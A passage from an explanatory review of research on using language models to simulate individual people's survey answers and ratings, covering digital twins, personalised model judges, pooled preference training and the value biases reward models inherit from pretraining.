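The overall figure mixes opinions with facts about people's lives, and the facts are easier to predict. With both sources in the prompt, Opus 5.5 was right on 81% of questions about facts and behaviour, 71% about politics and 69% about social and moral attitudes. The political and attitude questions are closer to what a model judge has to predict, and even there the improvement over demographics was large. On political questions, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.16 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. People's agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.56.

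Three of the authors later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies

Toubia and colleagues instead collected detail with a questionnaire that took participants in Twin-2K-500 nearly two and a half hours, spread over four sessions. The digital twins built from their answers predicted participants' responses 88% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis showed that average answers account for most of that accuracy. Peng and colleagues also object that Toubia and colleagues never compared the twins with demographic personas, and that they tested the twins mainly on famous experiments that could have been described in the model's training data.

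Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same participants back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, misleading news, luxury goods, privacy and taxes. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and had each person's twin, built with GPT-4.1, answer the same questions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
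|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No description | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without a description is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, which made the model's answers vary too.)

Going from 14 answers to 500 raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance, but it did improve the ordering of people. The correlation between twins and humans was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and clearly so for 97. The average correlation was 0.197, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome.

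The twins didn't predict group averages especially well either. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people at random would give about the same error.

Correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict and people's interactions with technology. They were lower for questions about politics, questions with a socially desirable answer, and questions that asked people to judge something favourably or unfavourably, such as how creative an idea was. Rating a chatbot's reply is also a judgement of this last kind.

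### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five.

The twins were too similar to each other, with answers that varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also stayed close to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no description, and 0.252 away from the real person's. This comparison is slightly biased against the twins, because human answers contain unpredictable noise while two answers from one model share the same tendencies. Even a good twin might therefore be closer to the default than to the person. When predictions track people this weakly, low variation reduces the average error, but it understates how much people disagree.

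Peng and colleagues call the twins' reliance on demographics stereotyping. Twins given the full record differed by only 0.132 from twins given demographics alone, so hundreds of extra answers changed their responses surprisingly little. That comparison has the same weakness, but a study of hidden fees offers more direct evidence. Conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did among both humans and twins, but the gap was larger among the twins because liberal twins were more supportive than liberal humans.

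Accuracy also varied from person to person. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. They found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes, less moderate politics, or religious attendance far from the middle of the range. One reason may be that some groups answer less consistently. When Park and colleagues grouped people by education and income, the groups their simulations predicted worst were also those whose own answers changed most in two weeks. The result for politics may partly reflect how accuracy was measured. Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, which favours people who choose middling answers, whereas Park and colleagues mostly required exact matches and found that moderates were the hardest political group to predict from interviews.

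The twins were also biased in particular directions. They were more likely than their humans to think that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were more favourable to technology, accepting hiring algorithms more readily and finding targeted advertising less intrusive. When rating creativity, they marked ideas down for having come from a human, a bias that would make a judge poorly suited to comparing human writing with a chatbot's.

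Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much, a pattern that Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They answered factual questions about fees and surcharges far more accurately than the people they represented. Unlike the humans, they also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

Zhang and Ma found the same pattern in newer models. In one question from Twin-2K-500, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary figure, which usually pulls their estimates towards it. Three of the models answered 54, the correct number, at least 93% of the time. In another question, about 45% of people typically turn down a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but with five of the models, the twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. The same could easily happen with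 chatbot replies. If Tom gives a reply a high score because he missed a mistake in it, a model that noticed the mistake will probably predict a lower score.

The twins did show human biases when the experiment was famous, but their responses were then closer to the published results than to those of the people they were meant to represent. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the classic demonstration concerns organ donation. The twins reproduced this effect strongly, although the participants did not show it. With green energy contracts, a less familiar version, only the participants showed the effect. In published research, reminders to think about accuracy make people less willing to share false news than true news. Two such reminders had no detectable effect on the participants, but one widened the twins' preference for true headlines by about 0.6 points on a six-point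 scale and the other by about 0.4.

### Better models

None of the other models that Peng and colleagues tried, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Nor did Centaur, a model trained on ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. The biggest improvement came from setting GPT-4.1 to give its most likely answer every time, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

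Zhang and Ma reran 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500 on six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with the 71.7% that Toubia and colleagues had reported, and the two best scores came from older DeepSeek models. Most correlations across people were below 0.30. More encouragingly, V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 experimental effects found in the human sample, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence about what the best models can do.

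Park and colleagues have the best evidence on how much newer models improve these predictions. When they switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the General Social Survey rose by 4.1 percentage points on average. They also ran a smaller comparison with 50 participants, using the same instructions throughout and only the interview in the prompt. Accuracy there rose by 5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol, to 70%. The same people matched their own answers 80% of the time, so the remaining gap is about twice as large as the improvement.

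It is less clear that newer models make better use of a description. Opus 5.5's gain over GPT-4o was only 0.2 points larger with the interview and survey answers together than with a demographic persona, and the true difference could be zero. Some of the gain may just come from more consistent answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer only 79% of the time when the researchers ran it twice, and once they corrected for this kind of randomness, the two models were about equal on this survey.

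Newer models can also be worse in some respects. Given only demographics, GPT-4o produced answers to the survey that varied 94% as much as people's did, compared with 70% for Opus 5.5.

### Richer descriptions

The case for richer descriptions is stronger, and Park and colleagues tested it by checking for the distortions that Peng and colleagues had listed. With a demographic persona, Opus 5.5 agreed with the model default 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, the same failure that Peng and colleagues had found. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. These simulations also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a purely demographic prediction (73% of questions versus 69%), which reversed the stereotyping result.

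The accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered. The gap between income groups shrank from 3.7 points to 2.6, but the gap by religious attendance grew slightly. The simulations still rated other people as more trustworthy than the participants did.

Economic games were again the main exception. In a trust game, participants sent 68% of their money to a stranger. The model sent 52% when given the richest descriptions, which drew on two hours of each person's life story, and 50% when given no description.

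The model can't be the main reason richer descriptions helped so much here and so little in the 19 studies. Even GPT-4o, working from interviews alone, predicted people's answers to graded questions on the General Social Survey with an average correlation of 0.51. (This type of correlation allows for coarse answer scales and tends to be higher than the usual one.) The correlation was 0.48 for personality traits and 0.09 for the economic games. The model, the people and the interviews were the same in all three cases, so the difference has to come from what the researchers asked.

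Another result from GPT-4o shows how much answers to similar questions help. Park and colleagues gave it 100 people's survey answers, removing only the question they wanted to predict, and it was right 64.3% of the time. When they removed the whole block of related questions, accuracy fell to 60.2%. Demographic personas had scored 56.2% in the full sample, so roughly half of what the survey answers added came from closely related questions. Zhang and Ma similarly found that their models predicted personality nearly as well from only the survey answers most relevant to it as from the full record.

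The participants in the 19 studies had answered hundreds of questions, but few that resembled the new ones. Peng and colleagues checked how much the record could have revealed by training XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 of those answers, its correlation with people's real answers stayed below 0.29. More examples might raise that figure, since 650 is not many for a record of 500 answers, but the result suggests that much of the missing information was never in the record. It also makes the twins' performance look better, because XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the correlation the twins reached with none.

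More detail of the same kind is therefore unlikely to improve predictions much. Peng and colleagues' 13,000-character summary worked about as well as the full record. Information close to the judgement being predicted would be more useful to a model judge, and a record of how Tom scored other chatbot replies is much closer to that judgement than his personality, politics or life story.

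## Predicting a person's judgements from their earlier ones

A researcher can put Tom's earlier ratings into a prompt, much as they would a biography. The prompt lists chatbot replies he has already scored, each with its score, and then the new reply. The model picks up a pattern from the examples and applies it to the new reply, a process researchers call in-context learning.

Ratings can carry information that a biography lacks. A model told only that Tom is irreligious has to infer how he feels about neutral answers to religious questions and how low he scores things that annoy him. If he gave a hedging reply about God a 20, that score is evidence of both. But he might have disliked the reply's hedging, length or tone, and a handful of scores will usually fit several explanations. Some researchers have therefore added reasons to the ratings.

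### PersonaJudge

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, Zeyu He and colleagues collected those reasons from 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset. In one task they chose the more helpful reply and in the other the more harmless one, with "neutral" as an option in both. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgements.

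Software logged the annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses as they worked. Afterwards they watched a replay of their own session and explained their choices aloud. The explanations took about five minutes per pair, compared with just under a minute for the judgement.

The researchers used 40 of each person's judgements as a pool of examples and tested the models on the other 60. For each test judgement, the model first predicted whether the person would have a preference at all. If so, it was prompted again to predict which reply the person would prefer; otherwise, the prediction was "neutral". The examples contained the judgement alone, the judgement with the interface log, the judgement with the spoken reasons, or all three. Combining these four formats with one, two, four or eight examples and four models gave 64 setups. The impersonal judge in the first row of this table followed the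 same two steps without any examples.

| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (impersonal judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These are averages over the models and the numbers of examples. Spoken reasons helped most, although on harmlessness their advantage over judgements alone was not statistically significant. Interface logs lowered accuracy with or without spoken reasons. The logs were long lists of events such as mouse coordinates, so a summary of, for example, how long the person spent on each reply might work better.

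The largest gain was on harmlessness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons reached 58.1%, up 9.9 points from 48.2% with no examples. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. After a correction for testing 64 setups, only three of the gains on harmlessness and none of those on helpfulness remained significant.

A control in which the model saw another annotator's examples instead gives better evidence that the examples convey something personal. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the advantage of the person's own examples grew from nothing with one example to about four points with four or eight, as it should if the model is learning about the person. On helpfulness, the advantage was already four points with one example and hardly grew, which is harder to explain. The researchers skipped the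 first step for two helpfulness annotators who seldom chose "neutral", which helps the personalised version however many examples it has, but two people out of 21 are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

### Always guessing the same label

If Tom compares 100 pairs of replies and answers "neutral" for 55 of them, a program that always predicts "neutral" will be right 55% of the time without reading the replies. This baseline uses information only about the person, whereas the item mean uses information only about the item. A judge that can't beat this baseline may have learned only Tom's most common answer, which doesn't help predict which of two chatbots he would prefer.

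Across all 64 setups, *PERSONAJUDGE* averaged 1.9 points below this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically significant. The next table covers only the pairs where at least two of the three annotators agreed.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The label most of the three annotators chose | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| The person's own most frequent label | 50.2% | 46.4% |
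| PersonaJudge, average of all setups | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The most frequent label overall | 45.1% | 34.3% |

(The first row is partly circular, because the person's own vote counts towards the majority.)

The average includes some poor setups. The best of the 64 scores roughly eight or nine points above the baseline on both tasks, but picking the top one from so many tends to inflate its score, so the margin would probably shrink in a new sample.

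The way the researchers chose examples may also have made the models' predictions worse. For the first step, they balanced "neutral" judgements against preferences, so an annotator who answered "neutral" nine times out of ten appeared in the prompt to do so half the time. This hid the information that the baseline uses. It matters because the impersonal judges chose "neutral" on only about 1% to 2% of harmlessness pairs, while the annotators chose it on 44%. Even with examples, the models chose it only 10% to 20% of the time. Stating in the prompt how often the person answers "neutral" might be an easy improvement.

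The researchers' main evidence that the models captured more than the group's view comes from the pairs where a person disagreed with the majority. The models gave the person's exact label for about 36% of these pairs, whereas predicting the majority label would always be wrong. But choosing randomly among the three labels would be right 33% of the time. The models also departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the person did, though some of that could reflect difficult pairs, on which people and models are both less predictable. The control with other people's examples is more convincing because it compares predictions for the same pairs.

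### Who is hardest to simulate

Accuracy for individual annotators, averaged over the setups, ranged from 38% to 57% on harmlessness and from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. On helpfulness, the annotators who most often answered "neutral" were by far the hardest to predict (the correlation between how often they did so and accuracy was −0.89), largely because the models correctly predicted only 24% of "neutral" judgements, compared with 58% to 68% of preferences. On harmlessness, the models correctly predicted 36% of "neutral" judgements, and the correlation was only −0.27.

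A "neutral" can also mean several things. Tom might think both replies are good, think both are useless, or be unable to decide. Examples that give all three the same label offer little to learn from.

People who often disagreed with the other annotators were harder to predict on both tasks. A personalised judge would help these people most, since an ordinary judge already does fairly well for anyone who agrees with the majority. Some of them may just be inconsistent, but no annotator judged the same pair twice, so there is no retest figure to show how consistent each of them was.

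### Reasons that a model makes up

Talking for five minutes about each judgement takes a lot of a person's time, so it would help if a model could write the reasons itself. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, tried this with 750 people from OpinionQA. They had GPT-4 write a plausible explanation, in the person's voice, for each of eight survey answers that person had given. For someone dissatisfied with their job, it might write about paperwork crowding out the work they enjoyed. The researchers then added the explanations to the persona alongside the answers.

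| What the persona contained | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight answers | 33.6% |
| Demographics | 45.7% |
| Demographics and eight answers | 49.6% |
| Demographics, answers and invented reasons | up to 54.4% |

In the best version, GPT-4 was told to base its explanations on the person's general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or interesting.

The invented reasons can't contain any new facts about the person, because GPT-4 wrote them from the same demographics and answers. They may help by spelling out connections that the model would otherwise miss. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step when it answered the new question didn't have the same effect (49.2%). Or the reasons may make GPT-4 more willing to answer, since it often refused to give an opinion when it had no persona. That can't easily explain the whole improvement, because the smaller Mistral 7B also improved,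 from 42.2% to 47.6%.

People's own reasons worked about as well as invented ones. Joshi and colleagues had 100 people explain nine of their answers, then tested the model on 21 other questions. Accuracy was 39.4% with demographics and answers, 46.7% with the best invented reasons and 48.5% with people's own reasons. The difference between the last two was not significant, and people's own reasons were only about a third as long as the invented ones.

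Invented reasons can also make predictions worse. GPT-4 predicted people's film ratings correctly 34.8% of the time from demographics and earlier ratings. Adding reasons based on a psychological theory of values raised this to 39.9%, but adding reasons written without such guidance lowered it to 24.8%. A made-up reason that is wrong about Tom could presumably mislead the model about every later rating.

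### Two hundred statements about values

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, gave a model a much longer record of each person's views. The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects, and the researchers rewrote its answers as plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, GPT-4o read up to 200 statements that the person had endorsed and predicted their answers to 39 other questions.

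GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics, 60.6% with 50 statements and 63.5% with 200. So the first 50 statements helped about as much as demographics did, and the next 150 raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

Always choosing the most common answer in the survey scored 65.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with 200 statements. But the statements contained enough information to do better. One simple method found the respondents whose answers most resembled the target person's and predicted the answer most of them had given. It scored 70.4% when it could search 1,600 people and 73.7% when it could search everyone else in the survey. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 74.7% after training on other people's answers. All three methods had the advantage of using other people's answers to the target questions, which GPT-4o was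 not given. Still, the results show that people's unpredictability doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's low score.

Those figures come from a version of the test that merged answers on the same side of a question, such as "very secure" and "quite secure". When Jiang and colleagues kept them separate, GPT-4o scored 35.6% with 200 statements, compared with 40.7% with demographics alone and 48.7% for always choosing the most common answer. The statements seem to have helped it predict which side a person was on much more than how strongly they felt, and a judge has to predict both to estimate Tom's score out of 100.

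### Short written profiles

A long list of ratings is hard to check. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) condensed people's ratings into short written summaries. One model read some of a person's ratings and listed the values that might explain them, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model read only this list and predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on ratings from half of the people and tested it on the other half.

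They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions, using the same loss as for reward models, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

$$I = \text{loss without the description} - \text{loss with the description}$$

On OpinionQA, the average loss was 0.987 with no information about the person and 0.829 with up to 32 of their other answers, so those answers contained 0.158 units of usable information. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the person's actual answer rose from 37% to 44%.

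| Information about the person | Accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0 |
| 1 answer | 53.9% | 0.023 |
| 4 answers | 58.0% | 0.081 |
| 8 answers | 60.0% | 0.117 |
| 16 answers | 61.4% | 0.143 |
| 32 answers | 62.3% | 0.158 |
| Demographics | 61.0% | 0.128 |
| Written profile | 60.3% | 0.117 |
| Written profile and demographics | 62.4% | 0.158 |

The profile kept 74% of the information in the answers, and adding demographics made up the rest. Eight answers also gave 74% of the benefit of 32. Similarly, accuracy in *PERSONAJUDGE* levelled off after four examples, and the improvement that Joshi and colleagues measured slowed after eight. These results show how much the models could get from examples that the researchers hadn't chosen to be especially informative, not that eight examples reveal most of what there is to know about someone.

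Demographics did well here because the survey was about politics. Ideology alone provided 0.091 units, while sex, race and education each provided 0.004 or less. On a dataset of hate speech ratings, all 18 demographic facts and attitudes together raised accuracy from 70.5% to 70.7% and gave only about 4% as much information as people's earlier ratings did.

On DICES, the collection of safety ratings, sorting people into just two profiles kept 60% of the information in their earlier ratings. One profile described people who tolerate offensive language and the other people who react strongly to it. When Sorensen and colleagues used four profiles instead, each contained people from every demographic group in similar proportions. Earlier ratings on DICES therefore mainly show how strict a person is in general. This helps predict whether they will call a conversation unsafe, but it is much less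 useful for predicting which of two replies they will prefer, because general strictness affects both replies equally. This may be one reason why the gains in *PERSONAJUDGE*, which used pairs, were small.

A profile is easy to read, and Tom could correct any mistakes in it. This matters because the profile is only a guess at his values, and different values can lead to the same ratings.

### Knowing the rater or knowing their group

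A model can also learn from a person's earlier ratings during training, instead of reading them in the prompt. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. One version of the model saw only the text. Another also saw the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third saw the text with an arbitrary number that identified the rater. This number can help only if the model learns during training how that person rates texts. Reward models trained to follow a single user rely on the same idea.

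The researchers first tested the models on new texts rated by people from the training data. Demographics improved the predictions a little on all five tasks, and the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone.

They then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. As expected, the identifying numbers did not help. Knowing a new rater's age, gender, race and education added almost nothing to what the text-only model could predict. Most of the texts had appeared in training with other people's ratings, so that model could already learn how people usually rated each one.

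Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater's combination of traits was unique in the data. Demographics helped less for raters who shared a common profile, such as White women in their fifties with a college degree. If the data contain only one Pacific Islander man in his late forties who left education after high school, his demographics identify him as well as an ID number would. The model had therefore learned the habits of individual raters rather than anything general about people like them.

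This result is limited because the four traits exclude politics and religion, the most informative traits in OpinionQA, and a few hundred raters per task may be too few to reveal small differences between groups. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in 2023, when demographics improved predictions and raters' ID numbers made them worse. Still, the finding shows a risk in testing a personalised judge. If the same people appear in training and testing, a model can seem to have learned how groups judge when it has only memorised individuals.

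### Questions unlike the earlier ones

Earlier answers help most when they are close to the judgement being predicted, as with interviews and survey records. Reading 200 of a person's statements greatly improved GPT-4o's predictions on some World Values Survey topics and did not improve them at all on others.

| Subject | No statements | 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
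| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Trust | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Political systems | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% |

The 200 statements came from all parts of the survey, so they usually included some on the same subject as the answer being predicted. Religious answers are correlated, and someone who prays every day probably also believes in God. The statements did not help GPT-4o predict views on economic questions, perhaps because those views are less consistent with one another or because GPT-4o did not find the pattern.

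Training on one kind of evidence doesn't prepare a model to use another kind either. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama to predict values from demographics and then gave it value statements instead, it scored 63.8%. Training it on value statements raised the score to 73.5%.

None of these studies used a person's ratings on one task to predict their ratings on a different task, as a developer would want to do after collecting Tom's views on a few hundred replies. The closest evidence comes from the ten annotators who did both tasks in *PERSONAJUDGE*. Those who often answered "neutral" on helpfulness also tended to do so on harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. The models' accuracy in predicting a person on one task was only weakly correlated with their accuracy in predicting that person on the other, at 0.18, and with ten people the true correlation could easily be zero. A judge that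 predicts Tom well on helpfulness would therefore need a separate test on harmlessness.

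## Why predictions move toward the majority and the model's own values

When a model has to answer as a particular person but can't tell what that person would say, it may give the answer most people give, or the answer it would have given if nobody had mentioned the person. These answers are often the same, because a model's default tends to resemble the majority view, as Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) note in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. But the two failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

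### Telling the two failures apart

A researcher can separate the pull toward the majority from the pull toward the model's own values only on items where the majority's answer differs from the model's default. To find these items, the researcher can ask the model each question several times without a persona, with the options in both orders, and compare its usual answer with the most common human one. On items where most people choose A and the model defaults to B, the researcher then adds the personas and scores the model's predictions for people who chose A separately from its predictions for people who chose B.

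| What the judge does | Correct for people who chose A | Correct for people who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the majority's answer | 100% | 0% |
| Returns the model default | 0% | 100% |
| Predicts each person perfectly | 100% | 100% |

Real judges will fall somewhere in between. The researcher should also repeat the comparison using the majority answer in each person's own group, since a judge told that Tom is irreligious may give whatever answer most irreligious people give.

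On a numerical scale, the average prediction can also show whether a model is moving toward the majority or toward its own values. In Park and colleagues' trust game, the amount the model sent stayed close to its default even with the richest descriptions, and well below what participants sent. If the model had fallen back on the human average, it would have got that average right, so it was moving toward its own values. The same researchers found that demographic personas agreed with the model default 75% of the time. That result is harder to interpret, because on many of those questions the default may also have been the most common answer.

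### From 70% of raters to every verdict

Pooled training can produce majority verdicts even when it works as intended. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer reply A and 30 prefer reply B, Bradley-Terry training settles at a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Putting 0.85 back into the Bradley-Terry formula recovers the 70:30 split, but a judge that only picks the higher-scoring reply discards this information. It picks A for everyone, so it agrees with all 70 majority raters and none of the other 30, and its accuracy is 70%.

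If 70% of raters prefer reply A, no rule that ignores who the rater is can do better than always predicting A, which matches 70% of them. Picking A at random 70% of the time would match only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma for a 51:49 split. Always choosing the more popular reply gives 49% of people the reply they like less every time, while choosing in proportion gives everyone the reply they like less about half the time.

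They compare this with a judge that learns who the user is before it chooses. If $z$ is the probability that a particular person prefers A, the best achievable accuracies are

$$\text{without identity: } \max(\mathbb{E}[z],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z]) \qquad \text{with identity: } \mathbb{E}[\max(z,\, 1-z)]$$

If 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, knowing who is choosing raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 100%. If all 100 people waver and each chooses A 70% of the time, knowing who is choosing doesn't improve accuracy. Both cases produce the same 70/30 split overall, so we can't tell from pooled data whether a personalised judge would help.

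Pooling also loses how strongly people feel. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that training on raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, in which each voter gives a reply one point for every other reply they rank below it. If Tom finds a reply insulting and Ruth finds it slightly better than the alternative, their votes count equally.

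Developers then train a chatbot on the scores, which can enlarge a small majority. Such training usually rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ is the reply's score, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. A gap of $\Delta$ between two scores multiplies the odds of the better reply by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained chatbot gives the majority's favourite this often:

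| β | 70% of raters prefer it | 51% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98% |

Model judges are usually chatbots that have had this kind of training. Dierking and colleagues propose an extra penalty that keeps each view near a chosen share of the chatbot's replies. This would keep the minority's reply from disappearing, but a chatbot that gives that reply 30% of the time could still give it to the wrong people.

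### How far personal rankings depart from the average

A public chatbot leaderboard also combines many people's judgments. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well such a leaderboard matches individual users' preferences, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. They took the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, ranked 20 models from each user's votes alone, and correlated each personal ranking with the overall one.

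With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. With Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, and they consider the Bradley-Terry figure the more sensitive measure of individual taste.

There are too few votes per user to support the stronger version of that conclusion. Users submitted 59 different queries on average, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of a typical user's votes. Even if everybody had the same taste, rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot by chance. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 can't come from differences in taste. A more likely reason is that Bradley-Terry estimates become unstable when a model has only a few wins or losses,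 whereas Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise, but the study doesn't include this check.

Some evidence suggests that the differences are partly real. A neural network that used people's topics and writing style predicted 18 users' Elo ratings of the models with 35% less error than the average ranking did, and their Bradley-Terry scores with 12% less. Those margins are probably inflated, because the researchers chose the network's design by its error on the same 18 people. Some of the improvement may also come from differences in what people ask. Someone who mostly wants help with code could rank the models differently from a novelist even if the two would agree about any particular reply.

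### A starting guess that keeps most of the weight

The second failure can be written as a weighted average:

$$\text{prediction} = (1-w) \times \text{starting guess} + w \times \text{what the persona suggests}$$

When $w$ is small, the persona moves the answer in the right direction but not far enough. For example, Ruth rated the even-handed reply about God 90, Tom rated it 20, and the mean of the five ratings was 60. If the persona points to exactly the right rating but $w$ is only 0.25, a judge that starts from the human mean predicts 67.5 for Ruth and 50 for Tom. A judge that starts from a model default of 75 predicts about 79 and 61. Both judges put Ruth and Tom 17.5 points apart instead of 70, so you can't tell from under-dispersion alone which starting guess was used. You can tell from the average prediction across the five ratings, which stays at 60 for the first judge and rises to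 about 71 for the second.

Studies of internal activity in models suggest that the default is a real feature of how models represent characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how this activity changes as a model plays different characters. The main direction of variation corresponded to how far the current character was from the trained assistant. Pushing the activity along this direction changed how readily the model took on other roles.

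Training can also make it harder for a model to depart from its default values. Dierking and colleagues took questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side and tested whether the models could still answer according to the other when explicitly told to. At first the models could follow either instruction, but as training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of which side the prompt asked for, including on topics left out of the training.

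A model might fail in this way because it can't tell which answer a collectivist would give, or because it can tell but gives the trained answer anyway. To find out which, the researchers asked the models which of the two answers expressed the value described. The models failed this recognition test on most of the questions where they had failed to follow the instruction. After further training on recognition questions alone, the Llama model rose from near zero to over 90% on both tasks and mostly kept its trained default. The recognition prompts closely resembled the instructions, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a similar task. Still, a developer may be able to make a judge better at adopting other standpoints without changing its own default.

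The training here was deliberately one-sided, while commercial models learn from a much broader mixture. The models could still argue for the other side in their own words for a while after they stopped choosing its answer, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the loss.

### What reward models inherit

Reward models also have a starting guess, because developers build them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Some came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, so any difference between two such models can't come from the majority's views.

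Exhaustive token search has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers exactly, without sampling replies. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, ranked "Freedom" highest.

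The researchers measured the pattern with 263 words from a psychologists' dictionary of terms for agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). They compared the ten models' scores for these words on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as the best thing than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

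The preference is relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. Gemma-based models favoured words about care, and this preference reversed, as expected, when the question was about the worst thing. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher in answer to both questions, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

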